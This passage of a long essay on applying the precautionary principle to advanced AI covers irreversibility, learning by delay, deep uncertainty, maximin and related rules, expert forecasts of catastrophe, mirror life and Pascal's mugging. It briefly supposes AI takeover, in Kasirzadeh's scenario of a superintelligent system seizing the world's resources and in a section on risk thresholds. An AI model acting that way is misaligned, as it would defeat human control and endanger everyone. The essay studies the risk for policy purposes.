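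But a decision that is formally reversible can become harder to reverse over time. In a 1989 case about an American environmental law, the judge Stephen Breyer reasoned that officials seldom tear down a project once it is nearly built, so a court may need to stop work before they have studied its effects. A hosted model could also become hard to withdraw if hospitals and banks came to depend on it. One defence is to promise in advance to withdraw the model under stated conditions. This gives up flexibility, but Sunstein observes that people sometimes pay to do that when they expect pressure or temptation later.

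### When waiting teaches nothing

The case for waiting in the example depends entirely on what the developer learns. If a period's delay revealed nothing, waiting would be worth 0 and the irreversible release would be worth 5, so releasing would be the better choice. Fisher says that the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting. The OECD also says that uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn must all be present before analysts adjust the usual cost-benefit rule.

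Waiting may be worthwhile even if tests are imperfect. Suppose the developer spends the waiting period on tests that never raise false alarms but miss some dangerous models. Waiting is then better than immediate release only if the tests catch more than about 71% of the dangerous models. A regulator who orders a pause therefore needs to judge how good the tests will be as well as how bad the harm is.

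Economists who have modelled AI adoption disagree mainly about how people learn. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster comes, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, which may be unable to give up AI language models even after seeing that students learn less.

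In this model, a sector should adopt the technology when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it. That loss is multiplied by the probability of being stuck, so if every sector could switch back freely, the loss would be zero and each sector would adopt the technology as soon as it was more productive. Irreversibility is the only reason for precaution in the model, because the planner is risk-neutral.

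Each year without a disaster makes a future one seem less likely. If people begin with a 10% belief that a disaster is coming, and such a disaster would arrive at a rate of 10% a year, their belief should fall to about 3.9% after ten years without one and about 1.5% after twenty. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Acemoglu and Lensman also find, more surprisingly, that a faster-growing technology calls for slower adoption, at least over long horizons. This is because the possible damage grows with the technology's capabilities, and a short delay gives up little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

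The weak point is the assumption that people learn at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes learning by doing, in which the chance of discovering a harm rises with use, so people learn nothing by delaying. If adoption can be reversed, it can be best to adopt the technology fully at once, even for a planner who expects it to do more harm than good in the short run. In the example of the recallable release, releasing is the better choice as long as the chance of danger is below two-thirds.

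Irreversibility restores some of the case for caution in Gans's model. In one example, a technology yields 10 per period at full use and has a 25% chance of being harmful, in which case it does 40 of damage per period. If adoption is irreversible, adopting the technology fully at once has an expected value of zero, the same as not adopting it. Adopting it halfway, and going further only if no harm appears, has an expected value of about 1.9. Some early use is needed to learn whether the technology is harmful, and limiting that use reduces the damage if it is.

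Each assumption about learning fits some AI risks. Before a model is released to the public, testers can measure how much it would help someone make a pathogen. A summary in Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers among the harms that are hard to assess without real use. Gans says he is concerned with these more familiar kinds of harm. His result can't extend to extinction, because the first clear evidence from real use would come too late for anyone to act on it.

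If a pause does teach something, its timing still matters. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares an early pause for safety research with a later one of the same length. If research is equally productive at every stage and its results carry over fully, the early pause is better, because waiting means continuing development without the protection the research would have brought, then pausing alongside more dangerous models. The later pause is better only if stronger models make research more productive, early findings would have gone out of date, and those gains outweigh the added danger.

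### Harm that outruns the response

A harm that people could repair in principle may still grow faster than they can respond. Suppose an AI system writes a program that spreads between computers and erases their data. It has infected 1,000 computers, and engineers need ten days to find the flaw and distribute a fix. If infections double every day, the program will reach about a million computers in that time. If they double every twelve hours, it could reach a billion, provided there are enough vulnerable machines. Owners with backups could restore all their data, but hospitals and water companies might not function until they did.

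Whether a harm is too fast therefore depends on how quickly people can respond to it. In the faster outbreak, a fix within five days would bring the total back down to a million. Investing in detection and repair can turn a harm that is too fast into one that ordinary risk management can handle.

Speed is a reason for precaution because when there will be no time to respond, safeguards have to be in place beforehand. In May 2010, for example, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, too quickly for any regulator to deliberate. The losses were partly reversible, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of the worst trades. Regulators then required exchanges to halt trading automatically in shares whose prices moved too sharply, a safeguard that nobody could have designed during the crash.

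Carbon dioxide accumulates over generations, which leaves plenty of time to respond, but some of it stays in the atmosphere for centuries. Official schemes differ in how they combine speed and irreversibility. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers them separately, while OpenAI looks for harms that are "instantaneous or irremediable", so either is enough. A scheme that required harms to be sudden would exclude slow but lasting ones like climate change.

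### Catastrophes that build up slowly

Some philosophers think AI could cause this kind of harm. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

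Her illustration is set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. A cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and governments are too preoccupied with their own emergencies to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

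Kasirzadeh answers the usual objection, that humanity has recovered from past collapses of civilisations, by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected. She points to how quickly Covid-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but economies and supply chains largely recovered, so it is poor evidence that the damage is permanent. A sceptic could accept every earlier step in her scenario and still reject the step from widespread breakdown to irreversible collapse, which is the least developed.

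The scenario also ends quickly, with a cyberattack. Assessors who tested only that final event for suddenness might flag the attack but miss the decades of damage to public trust and institutions that made it deadly. By the time of the attack, precautions against cyberattacks would be too late to repair that damage.

Defenders of a suddenness test can reply that gradual harms give people time to notice and correct them. The ozone layer is a strong example. Scientists warned in 1974 that certain industrial chemicals could destroy it, governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the layer is now recovering. Nobody had to prove the chemicals safe in advance. Kasirzadeh herself gives this reply some support by recommending monitoring for early signs of instability, which would be pointless if slow harms could not be corrected.

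Slow harms can be corrected only if the means of correction survive. In Kasirzadeh's account, society becomes less able to correct itself as the damage mounts. False information is a clear example, because a public that no longer agrees on basic facts will find it hard to agree that false information is a problem. Damage to the ozone layer, by contrast, did not weaken the scientists who measured it or the governments that acted.

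The banking system before 2008 shows how a slow harm can also stay hidden. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh describes how banks held less and less cash in reserve over decades of deregulation. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, which prevented the small failures that might have prompted stricter rules. The system looked sound until it was close to breaking. After the crisis, central banks made more use of stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a sudden shock.

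Precaution should depend on whether people will know enough to act while they can still correct the harm. Requiring every risk to be sudden is too narrow, because a slow harm may leave as little time to respond as a fast one if the first clear sign comes near the end. A harm that will take decades seldom justifies halting a technology at the outset, but it can justify measuring the damage early and keeping alternatives in working order so that a later halt remains possible.

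### Steps too small to trigger precaution

Vredenburgh uses accumulative risk to raise a further problem for the precautionary principle. Even a version that rules out only policies with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm leaves open whether decision-makers should judge decisions one at a time or as a series. Each new AI system may add very little risk, so a regulator who considers it alone will see a large benefit and a negligible danger. A regulator applying the principle this way is likely to favour deployment, but is likely to favour caution when applying it to all such decisions together.

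She draws on work by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, who argues that the problem remains even when people know they are near the limit. Suppose a government would act against a total risk of about 1%, and each deployment adds a hundredth of a percentage point. The government should stop around the hundredth deployment, but because "about 1%" is not an exact threshold, no single deployment ever seems to make the difference, and the government can always justify one more.

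Decisive risks can have the same structure. If each slightly more capable model adds a little to the chance of a sudden takeover, every release may stay below the threshold, even though the takeover itself would be abrupt. A regulator who reviews a thousand models separately could therefore approve them all, even if their combined risk is above the threshold.

A fixed limit on total risk would answer much of this objection, because it sets in advance which decisions are counted together and how much risk is too much. It works less well for accumulative risk. When harms reinforce one another, the danger of adding an AI system to a hospital depends on which other systems the power company and the banks are using, so no developer can work out its own share of the risk. Someone would have to review the combined effect periodically, as central banks now do for banks. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians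 will take such a broad view, given how short-sighted they have been about climate change.

The alternative is to wait for an accident that shocks people into action. Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, in the paper Vredenburgh is commenting on, consider this a more promising route to a ban on dangerous AI than careful reflection. Vredenburgh thinks it would fail for some accumulative risks, because a system that absorbs every shock until it collapses produces no accident in time to prompt action. She adds that a regulator who deliberately kept safety rules loose in the hope of an accident would be using its victims as a means to help others. Gans's planner does not intend anyone to be hurt, but a milder version of the worry applies to learning by doing, because rapid adoption reveals harms sooner partly by causing people to suffer them sooner.

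### What delay costs for good

Delay also causes permanent losses. Sunstein notes that if a government postpones an oil project in Alaska for five years, people go without the oil they would have used in those years. If it postpones an AI system that would have improved cancer diagnosis, some patients will die who would have lived. Precautions can also have lasting side effects. For example, a country that gives up coal to protect the climate may build nuclear plants, which carry their own risk of permanent damage.

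American courts have faced this problem when deciding whether to halt projects temporarily. Some once presumed that environmental harm was irreparable and that they should normally stop the work. They made an exception where stopping it would also do irreparable environmental harm, for example by letting an infection spread through a forest because diseased trees could not be removed. In 1987 the Supreme Court rejected the presumption and told judges to balance the harms on both sides, though it expected the balance to usually favour protecting the environment when environmental injury was likely.

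The release example can include such losses. Waiting is worth 9 when the first period's benefits are 10. If those benefits were above 14, perhaps because the model could find security flaws before criminals did, the irreversible release would be better than waiting, even though the danger would be the same.

A government that regrets a pause can usually end it, which gives delay an advantage over an irreversible release, even though the benefits lost during the pause cannot be recovered. That advantage disappears if the opportunity expires during the pause. If a less careful developer released a similar model in that time, for example, the cautious developer would have given up the benefits of release without preventing any harm.

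## Uncertainty: when probabilities cannot be trusted

In the earlier example of publishing a model's weights, waiting was better than an irreversible release because there was a 10% chance that the model was dangerous. If the chance had been below about 7%, immediate release would have been better. A developer who cannot tell whether the true figure is 1% or 30% cannot use this calculation to decide, and many people think everyone is in that position with the most extreme AI risks. Some philosophers and lawyers conclude that such risks call for a decision rule that doesn't use probabilities.

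### Risk and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished "risk," where people can measure the odds, from "uncertainty," where they cannot. John Maynard Keynes gave the best-known examples in 1937. He wrote that "we simply do not know" about matters such as the prospect of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead, whereas roulette is not uncertain in this sense and life expectancy is only slightly so.

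Uncertainty comes in degrees. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, describes "bounded" uncertainty, in which a regulator knows that the chance of a disaster lies between, say, 10% and 20%, but nothing more. In pure uncertainty, the regulator can list the possible outcomes but doesn't know their odds. In ignorance, the regulator cannot even list the outcomes. Deep uncertainty, as most writers use the term, covers pure uncertainty and bounded cases where the bounds are very wide. It can arise because an event has no precedent or because the parts of a system interact in ways that nobody can predict, and both are true of advanced AI.

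Calculating expected value requires a probability for every outcome, which the analyst doesn't have under deep uncertainty. One old remedy treats all the outcomes as equally likely. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, and it also gives different answers depending on how the analyst lists the outcomes. A regulator who lists "disaster" and "no disaster" gets a 50% chance of disaster, while one who lists "disaster", "modest benefit" and "large benefit" gets 33%. Keynes noticed that people also fall back on habits, such as assuming that the future will resemble the past. Anyone who expects AI to turn out well because earlier technologies did is relying on that habit, which Keynes thought "liable to collapse" when people know very little about the future.

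Sometimes the missing probabilities make no difference to the decision. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth adopting whatever the odds. Sunstein recommends this kind of break-even analysis wherever the bounds allow it. It fails when the same technology might bring either enormous benefits or a catastrophe, and the case for a different decision rule applies to those choices.

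### Letting the worst case decide

The best-known alternative is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It requires only a ranking of the outcomes, without probabilities. As a general rule, it is far too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of a choice between an option that yields 7 or 6 and one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

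The philosopher John Rawls used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to argue for his principles of a just society, but he regarded it as a rule of thumb for special circumstances. Another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, turned those circumstances into a test for environmental policy in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He would let the worst case decide only if four conditions hold:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
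- The people choosing care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have outcomes that people could hardly accept.
- The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner illustrates this with a choice between an option that brings either $100 or a bullet and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knew that the chance of the bullet was one in ten million might well take the first option, but without any idea of the odds, they would be foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50.

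Gardiner argued that climate change meets his conditions, partly because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein disagrees about the cost, expecting that eliminating the worst climate scenarios would mean much higher energy prices and more unemployment and poverty, which nobody could care "very little" about. Gardiner also thought there was a reasonable case that genetically modified crops meet the conditions, an example that Sunstein says now looks badly out of date. The four conditions may be sound, but people can easily misjudge whether a particular technology meets them. A reply to Gardiner, *There is no core to precaution* (2009), goes further and denies that any single rule captures what people mean by precaution, citing the variety of precautionary practices in navigation.

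In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005), Sunstein proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. Under this principle, regulators might do best to identify the worst-case scenarios and choose the approach that eliminates the worst of them. His 2024 article makes the rule depend on how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and on what people lose by avoiding it. Suppose that allowing a new technology might turn out $2 billion a year better than a ban or $10 million worse. Maximin favours the ban. Sunstein would allow the technology if a $10 million loss is not serious, and he thinks regulators can often make such rough comparisons without any probabilities. They do need to know how much better or worse the outcomes are, not just how they rank.

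Gardiner allows maximin only when the forgone gains are small, whereas Sunstein thinks larger forgone gains weaken the case for it by degrees. One objection to Gardiner's version is that it is trivial, because hardly anyone needs a principle to tell them to avoid a catastrophe when doing so means giving up almost nothing. Sunstein's version applies to more of the disputes that governments actually have, but it gives less guidance in them. He admits that no simple rule can settle the hardest cases, and says that strong protective measures are reasonable where waiting to learn more would be imprudent, even if those measures are somewhat excessive.

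He tolerates excess only up to a point, because money is limited. He imagines a society that faces up to a thousand possible catastrophes with unknown odds, along with many very bad but not catastrophic hazards, some of them 90% likely. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on preventing the first few catastrophes and have nothing left for harms that are almost certain to happen.

### A worked example

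Suppose a government must decide whether developers may proceed with a powerful new kind of AI system or must pause. The system is either safe or dangerous. If it is dangerous, some harm occurs even with a pause, perhaps because a few developers abroad carry on and do limited damage.

| | System is safe | System is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | +100 | −1,000 |
| Pause | 0 | −50 |

The worst outcome of proceeding is −1,000 and the worst outcome of pausing is −50, so maximin favours the pause. The expected values depend on *p*, the probability that the system is dangerous:

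Proceed: 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* = 100 − 1,100*p*

Pause: −50*p*

Pausing has the higher expected value only if 1,050*p* is greater than 100, so *p* must exceed about 9.5%. At 5%, proceeding is worth 45 and pausing −2.5. At 20%, proceeding is worth −120 and pausing −10.

Maximin would lead to the same choice if the gain from proceeding were 100,000 instead of 100, because it compares only the worst outcomes. Two other rules also need no probabilities, but they take some account of the gain.

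The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested scoring each option by a weighted average of its worst and best outcomes. The weight on the worst outcome measures the decision-maker's pessimism. A weight of 1 is equivalent to maximin, and a weight of 0 counts only the best outcome. In this example the government should pause if its weight is above about 0.095. This is the same figure as before because each option has only two outcomes and the bad ones occur together. But the weight reflects an attitude, so no evidence about the system could show that 0.05 is too low or 0.3 too high. A government that used the rule would have to justify its pessimism to people who did not share it.

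Minimax regret measures how far each outcome falls short of the best the government could have achieved in the same circumstances, and picks the option whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smaller. If the system is safe, pausing has a regret of 100, the missed gain. If it is dangerous, proceeding has a regret of 950. The rule therefore favors pausing, but unlike maximin, it would switch to proceeding if the possible gain rose above 950. With two options and two states of the world, however, minimax regret always gives the same answer as treating the states as equally likely, so using it here amounts to assuming the arbitrary 50% again.

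Maximin and minimax regret can favour different options as the cautious one. In an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a lake seems to be dying, and officials could treat it with iron acetate, which would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Scientists disagree about whether treatment would save the lake or whether the lake will recover or die regardless. Hansson values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to animals at −5. The worst outcome is −17 with treatment and −12 without it, so maximin favours leaving the lake alone. The greatest regret from leaving it alone is 7, if treatment would have saved it. The greatest regret from treating it is 5, if treatment makes no difference to the lake, so minimax regret favours treatment. Hansson considers maximin the truly precautionary rule because he takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst outcome. Other writers prefer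 minimax regret because it counts the benefits that people give up.

### When pausing could also end in catastrophe

Maximin gives a clear answer in the AI example because only one option can lead to catastrophe. Suppose instead that, if the system is dangerous, pausing leads to a loss of 900 because less careful developers build it anyway. Maximin still favours pausing, since −900 is better than −1,000, but pausing now has the higher expected value only if the system is more likely than not to be dangerous. If the loss from pausing rises to 1,000, proceeding is at least as good whether or not the system is dangerous, so there is no longer a reason to pause.

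A pause could also be followed by a catastrophe from another source, such as a pandemic that only the new system could have stopped.

| | System is safe | System is dangerous | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | +100 | −1,000 | +100 |
| Pause | 0 | −50 | −1,200 |

Maximin now favours proceeding, because −1,000 is better than −1,200. It would do so even if the chance of a dangerous system were 20% and the chance of the pandemic 0.1%, which would make the expected value −120 for proceeding and about −11 for pausing. If someone revised the pandemic estimate to −990, maximin would favour pausing again. The government's decision would then depend on a small difference between two guesses about how bad the disasters would be, however unlikely the disasters were.

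Phillips-Robins thinks this is the normal situation. AI might cure humanity's worst diseases or destroy humanity, and research on new pathogens might prevent the next pandemic or cause it. He adds that policies seldom remove a worst case completely. No policy rules out a deadly pandemic, for example, so maximin cannot choose between policies on that basis. Gardiner could answer that his rule applies only to realistic outcomes, which might exclude the pandemic that only one AI system can stop. But excluding it requires at least a rough judgement of how likely it is.

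### Mirror bacteria and advanced AI

Of Gardiner's conditions, the one about small gains most clearly separates AI from some other feared technologies. Research on "mirror life," for example, comes close to meeting it.

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth uses mainly one form of each. DNA, for instance, is always right-handed. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. Immune defences, antibiotics and the viruses that normally prey on bacteria might not work against it, so it could spread largely unchecked through people, crops and wild animals. Nobody can say how likely this is, since nothing similar has ever existed. It might not, for example, find enough food outside a laboratory.

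In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of these dangers in the journal *Science*. They argued that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to make one. Some of the scientists had been working towards mirror cells.

Two years after the warning, no research group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), and experts think that making one would take another 10 to 30 years. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the research organisation RAND, confirms that none yet exists. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists want to ban the research or restrict it heavily. But the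 technical obstacles are shrinking. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board said that laboratories had already built enzymes that copy mirrored genetic material, and warned that further progress could enable a wider range of people to attempt a mirror organism.

Giving up mirror bacteria would sacrifice little because most of the expected benefits come from mirror molecules, which chemists can make without a living mirror cell. Mirror versions of some proteins last longer in the body and are less likely to provoke an immune reaction, which could make them useful as drugs. The main loss would be a possible cheap way of producing them. Restricting earlier stages of the research would sacrifice more. Ireland describes a concern that work on mirror molecules, combined with separate efforts to build an ordinary cell from scratch, could eventually enable someone to make a mirror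 cell. But banning either line of work would mean losing medicines and basic science. The condition about small gains is therefore easy to meet for the organism itself but much harder for the research that leads up to it.

Advanced AI as a whole does not meet the condition. Sunstein warns that eliminating its worst-case scenarios would also eliminate "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. Under Gardiner's test, uncertainty about extinction therefore does not justify giving up the technology, even if the other three conditions hold.

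A defender of a permanent ban could reply that no amount of wealth or medicine makes up for extinction. The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets Gardiner's condition in roughly this way: gains count for little when they cannot compensate for the worst outcome. This reading has the same weakness as ranking options only by their chance of ruin, because people would have to give up almost anything to make a very unlikely disaster slightly less likely.

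A more promising reply is to apply the condition to narrower choices. If a developer delays a model by three months for further tests, the public goes without the new model's improvements for three months. This may be a small loss for most users, though perhaps not for a patient whose treatment depends on those improvements. Gardiner's principle could thus support tests, safeguards and short delays even where it doesn't support a ban.

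### Whether deep uncertainty exists

Some economists think none of this is necessary because deep uncertainty does not exist. Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction, arguing that "we may treat people as if they assigned numerical probabilities" to every conceivable event. Phillips-Robins calls deep uncertainty incoherent in practical policymaking and gives the example of commuters who say nobody could put a number on the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow. They take the subway anyway, so they must think the chance is very small.

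The "Dutch book" argument tries to show that people who refuse to use probabilities are irrational. Suppose someone will pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow, and another $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if it doesn't. They will spend $120 and collect $100 whatever the weather. A person can avoid such guaranteed losses only if their betting prices obey the laws of probability, which here means the two prices must add up to $100.

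Phillips-Robins accepts that people can refuse to bet, but says that governments can't avoid policy choices in the same way, because doing nothing about a new technology is also a choice. If a government chooses badly, society is worse off, just as a bad gambler would be.

He is right that governments cannot avoid choosing, but their choices reveal much less than his argument requires. In the worked example, a government that pauses is acting as if the chance of danger were above 9.5%. It would make the same choice at 10% and at 90%, so nobody can infer its probability from the pause. Nor is an implied probability a good reason for a decision just because someone can calculate it. Sunstein points out that his two Labradors also behave as if they had estimated the risk from cars and strangers. The philosopher Jon Elster similarly argued that a political scientist could be pressed into giving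 a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would think of acting on the figure.

Friedman's claim is also doubtful as a description of behaviour. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn than the second, whether they are betting on red or on black. No single probability explains both preferences, because red and black cannot both be less than 50% likely in the second urn.

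A more constructive answer is to represent beliefs with a range of probabilities, called imprecise probability. Someone who thinks the chance of an event lies between 2% and 30% might pay up to $2 for a ticket worth $100 if it happens, sell such a ticket for $30 or more, and decline to trade at any price in between. Nobody can force a guaranteed loss on this person. The Dutch book argument shows that a person's prices must not contradict one another, but it supports a single exact probability only if people must be willing to take one side of every bet.

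One cautious rule for using such a range is to work out each option's expected value at every probability within it, then choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Applied to the original version of the AI example, the rule gives these results:

| Range for the chance of danger | Lowest expected value of proceeding | Lowest expected value of pausing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 45 | −2.5 | Proceed |
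| 2% to 30% | −230 | −15 | Pause |
| 15% to 40% | −340 | −20 | Pause |

The range-based rule applies maximin to probability estimates instead of outcomes, and it avoids some of maximin's excesses. Phillips-Robins imagines a heart drug that would save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a serious long-term danger that the trials missed. A regulator following maximin would reject the drug, but one using the range-based rule could approve it if they were confident that the chance of danger was at most 0.01%.

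Imprecise probabilities can also lead people to turn down a sure gain. The philosopher Adam Elga describes two bets on the same event. One wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't, and the other wins $15 if it doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5, but a cautious person with a wide enough range of probabilities for the event might turn down each bet if they were offered separately. The natural remedy is to judge the two bets together, which is easier for someone who knows that the second is coming.

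The charge of incoherence therefore fails, but much of Phillips-Robins's practical advice still holds. He says that the right response to poor estimates is to improve them, and notes that rules of thumb such as precaution are open to the same psychological biases. Sunstein believes that deep uncertainty is real but thinks its pure form is "pretty rare" in regulation, since officials can usually set some bounds. When they can, they have little reason to ignore probabilities altogether.

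Precaution might not need deep uncertainty. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk-avoidance, which means giving extra weight to worse outcomes, is a better basis for the precautionary principle than a dislike of unknown odds. A government could give worse outcomes this extra weight even if it knew the odds exactly. One way to model risk-avoidance is to square the probability of doing better than the worst case before calculating an option's value. In the worked example, this lowers the chance of danger that would justify a pause from 9.5% to about 4.9%.

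### How far forecasts of AI catastrophe diverge

Forecasts of AI catastrophe differ enough to make any single probability hard to defend. Druzin and colleagues combine the results of two 2022 surveys as if the same people had answered both. In one, researchers said only whether they agreed with a statement about a disaster on the scale of nuclear war. In the other, by the research group AI Impacts, respondents estimated how likely it was that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. The median estimate was 5%, but 48% of respondents said at least 10%, and a quarter said zero.

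The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar division in a 2022 tournament, which asked participants for the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 12% among experts on AI risk and about 2.1% among superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. For extinction, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The participants spent months exchanging arguments, with prizes for the most persuasive, but the gap hardly narrowed.

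Forecasters' records on short-term questions do not show which group is right about extinction. When the institute checked the tournament's early forecasts in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts had put it at 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Accuracy on questions like this had little relationship to how worried people were about extinction. In many fields, forecasters eventually lose credibility when events prove them wrong, but nobody would be left to check these forecasts if humanity went extinct.

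Narrower questions may produce more useful numbers. In another study in 2025, the institute asked specialists for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems, but fell back to 0.4% if there were also strong safeguards on AI models and the sale of synthetic DNA. A regulator can compare these figures with the cost of the safeguards. The figures are still only judgements, and most of the specialists did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, although tests showed that one model had already done so.

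Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, write that experts still lack a stable scientific consensus, and attribute this to the speed of technological change. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, think that nobody can list everything that might go wrong, which is a deeper problem than missing probabilities. If they are right, maximin has a problem too, because the worst outcome on an incomplete list may not be the worst that could happen.

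Carpenter and colleagues propose having one group write detailed accounts of possible disasters while insurance underwriters separately estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The US government already asks insurers for something similar on terrorism. In 2024 it told them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues expect the exercise to reveal neglected dangers and also to calm some fears, because a frightening story can look much less likely once someone has to spell out each step. The exercise would still miss some dangers, and the likelihood of those it revealed would remain uncertain.

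Disagreement about probabilities does not always prevent a decision. With the payoffs in the worked example, the break-even probability is 9.5%, so a government that accepted the superforecasters' 2.1% would proceed and one that accepted the experts' 12% would pause. If the possible loss were 10,000 instead of 1,000, the break-even probability would fall to about 1%, and a government that accepted either forecast would pause. The people who answered zero in the AI Impacts survey would still object, however large the loss, unless they were given a reason to believe that the danger exists.

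## Plausibility: how much evidence a feared harm needs

Regulators also need a criterion of plausibility, because a made-up disaster can meet the criteria of severity, irreversibility and deep uncertainty. Suppose someone warns that switching on a new data centre will wake a creature under the seabed that kills everyone on Earth. The harm would be total and permanent, and nobody has data to estimate its probability because nothing like it has ever happened. A regulator could dismiss the warning only because it is implausible.

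### What bare possibility lets in

The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that a precautionary rule defeats itself if it sets no minimum for evidence. He divided every version of the precautionary principle into three parts: a damage condition, which specifies the harm; a knowledge condition, which specifies how well the evidence must link an activity to that harm; and a remedy, which specifies what to do. In the version he called the "catastrophe principle", the harm is catastrophic and the knowledge condition requires only that the activity could possibly cause it. Turner and Hartzell (2004) build on this analysis in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*.

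Under that rule, a government must ban the data centre because of the creature. But the rule also forbids the ban, because the ban might itself cause a catastrophe, perhaps by shutting down computers that would have detected an asteroid in time to deflect it. The objection resembles a reply to Blaise Pascal, who argued that the mere possibility of eternal suffering is reason enough to believe in God. His critics answer that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe out of prudence and rewards those who follow the evidence.

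Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002), in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, found no authoritative version of the principle that requires action on a bare possibility. Manson's argument therefore does not refute the Rio Declaration. But Sandin and colleagues also found that most versions do not state how much evidence is enough. A 1985 Swedish chemicals law was a rare exception, requiring a "reasonable scientific foundation".

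The philosopher Daniel Steel proposes using the least demanding evidence requirement that keeps the precautionary principle from forbidding its own remedy, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The evidence needed therefore depends on the remedy. A permanent ban on advanced AI would need strong evidence, because there are fairly credible ways it could itself lead to disaster, for instance if less careful developers carried on in secret. Three months of extra testing would need less evidence.

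Expected value calculations also handle far-fetched disasters poorly. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun, so he asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the man can and will keep any promise he makes at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days of life. Pascal hands over the wallet because the expected gain is 100 happy days, compared with the one he gives up.

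Every quantity in the story is finite, so refusing to treat any loss as infinite does not help. Pascal's mistake is to settle on a probability before he hears how much he is promised. Earlier in the conversation, he more sensibly gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting back ten times his money but thinks a return of 2,000 times is much less likely. If the probability always fell as fast as the promise grew, the expected gain would never become large, but nothing guarantees that the probability will fall that fast.

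Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, discusses a version of Pascal's mugging that looks more like a demand for precaution. A stranger threatens to start a nuclear war unless he gets your wallet. A one-in-a-billion chance of several billion deaths is an expected loss of several lives, which is worse than losing a wallet. Balfour (2021), in *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, replaces magic with plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act will affect it, which makes the mugging harder to dismiss as fantasy.

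### A minimum probability

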